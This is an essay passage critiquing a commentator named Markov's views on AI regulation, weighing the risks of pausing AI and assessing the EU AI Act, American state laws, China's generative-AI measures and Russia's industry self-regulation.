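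If the risk from AI is only 0.1%, the same pause would have to remove nearly half of it. A fifty-year halt, such as Yudkowsky might accept, would add 4.5 percentage points of risk, so even at Ord's figure it would have to remove nearly half the risk from AI. Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is close to certain without a halt, so by his estimate the benefit would still clearly outweigh the added risk. These figures are rough guesses, but they show that the danger of slowing AI can't settle the matter alone. Markov also needs the risk from AI to be small, and for that he relies on his doubtful case against an intelligence explosion.

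In October 2025, 800 people, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, made a narrower appeal for a ban on developing superintelligence until it could be done safely, according to *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). Such a ban would still allow most of the tools that Markov hopes will protect humanity, unless the protection he has in mind requires superintelligence, which he does not expect to arrive suddenly anyway.

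### A law on matrix multiplication

Komarova compares AI to matrix multiplication and asks whether it makes sense to write one law for all of it. Markov agrees that a law to regulate AI sounds absurd if "artificial intelligence" is replaced with "matrix multiplication", but he admits that the analogy is inexact. Neural networks do spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, but an explosives law could equally be called a law on rapid chemical reactions, and countries still need one.

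Markov's serious point is that AI covers many technologies with very different uses and risks. This is true, but it creates a problem for his argument about existential risk. If AI is too varied to regulate with a single law, he can't make the general claim that it works in humanity's favour either.

Markov describes four approaches to regulating AI and prefers the American one, which combines standards for particular fields with some state laws and has no general federal act. His description of the American approach was broadly accurate in December 2025, although some states had begun to regulate AI itself. California, for example, passed a law that September requiring developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

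Markov is harshest about the European Union's AI Act of 2024. He calls it a giant document of several hundred pages and says that if developers of large language models met all its requirements, their models would never appear. He adds that Europe makes special exceptions for companies such as the French developer Mistral and uses the law against foreigners.

The Act takes up 144 pages in the EU's official journal, and most of it regulates uses. It bans a few, such as some forms of social scoring, sets strict conditions for others, including credit scoring, and leaves most AI alone. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, whose developers must document them, summarise the training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers of models whose training took more than 10^25 operations have additional duties, including testing for serious risks. Since most of those operations are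 part of matrix multiplications, this rule resembles the law that Markov jokes about. Legislators used the threshold as a rough sign of how capable a model is likely to be.

These duties began in August 2025, and Mistral released a new large model that December. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also kept releasing models in Europe. These releases make it hard to believe that the law prevents such models from existing, though they don't prove full compliance, because the Commission could not fine model developers until August 2026.

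What he says about Mistral is partly true. The company lobbied for lighter rules while the EU was negotiating the law, and the French government supported it. But the resulting exemptions cover freely available open models from any country, so Chinese and American developers can use them too. European companies have the same duties as foreign companies that sell in Europe.

Markov has better support for calling the law half-baked. In November 2025 the Commission itself proposed delaying the conditions for high-risk uses such as credit scoring by up to sixteen months from August 2026, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Yet those conditions are close to what Markov asked for in the same interview when he discussed the refused loan. They include checks on data, documentation, human oversight and an assessment before release.

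Markov is much kinder to China, whose rules he describes as goals and priorities with almost no penalties except blocking a service. The 2023 measures on generative AI that he cites refer to other laws for penalties, including the personal data law, which allows fines of up to 5% of a company's annual turnover. The measures also make providers responsible for illegal content their systems generate, and many public chatbots need a security assessment and registration before release. Markov said that roughly this demand would have prevented Photoshop, but China has produced some of the world's best image generators and language models under it.

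Markov says Russia's approach resembles the American one but gives a larger role to self-regulating bodies, above all the AI Alliance, whose members promise to follow common standards. He suggests that such bodies, with state accreditation, could eventually issue licences for riskier uses. Industry experts can update a standard faster than a parliament can amend a law, but Sberbank, a leading member of the alliance, would be helping to set the rules for its own lending systems. The Post Office case, Markov's strongest example of harm from an algorithm, shows the danger of leaving the checks to the organisation that runs it, because the Post Office investigated and prosecuted its own subpostmasters and vouched for its own software.
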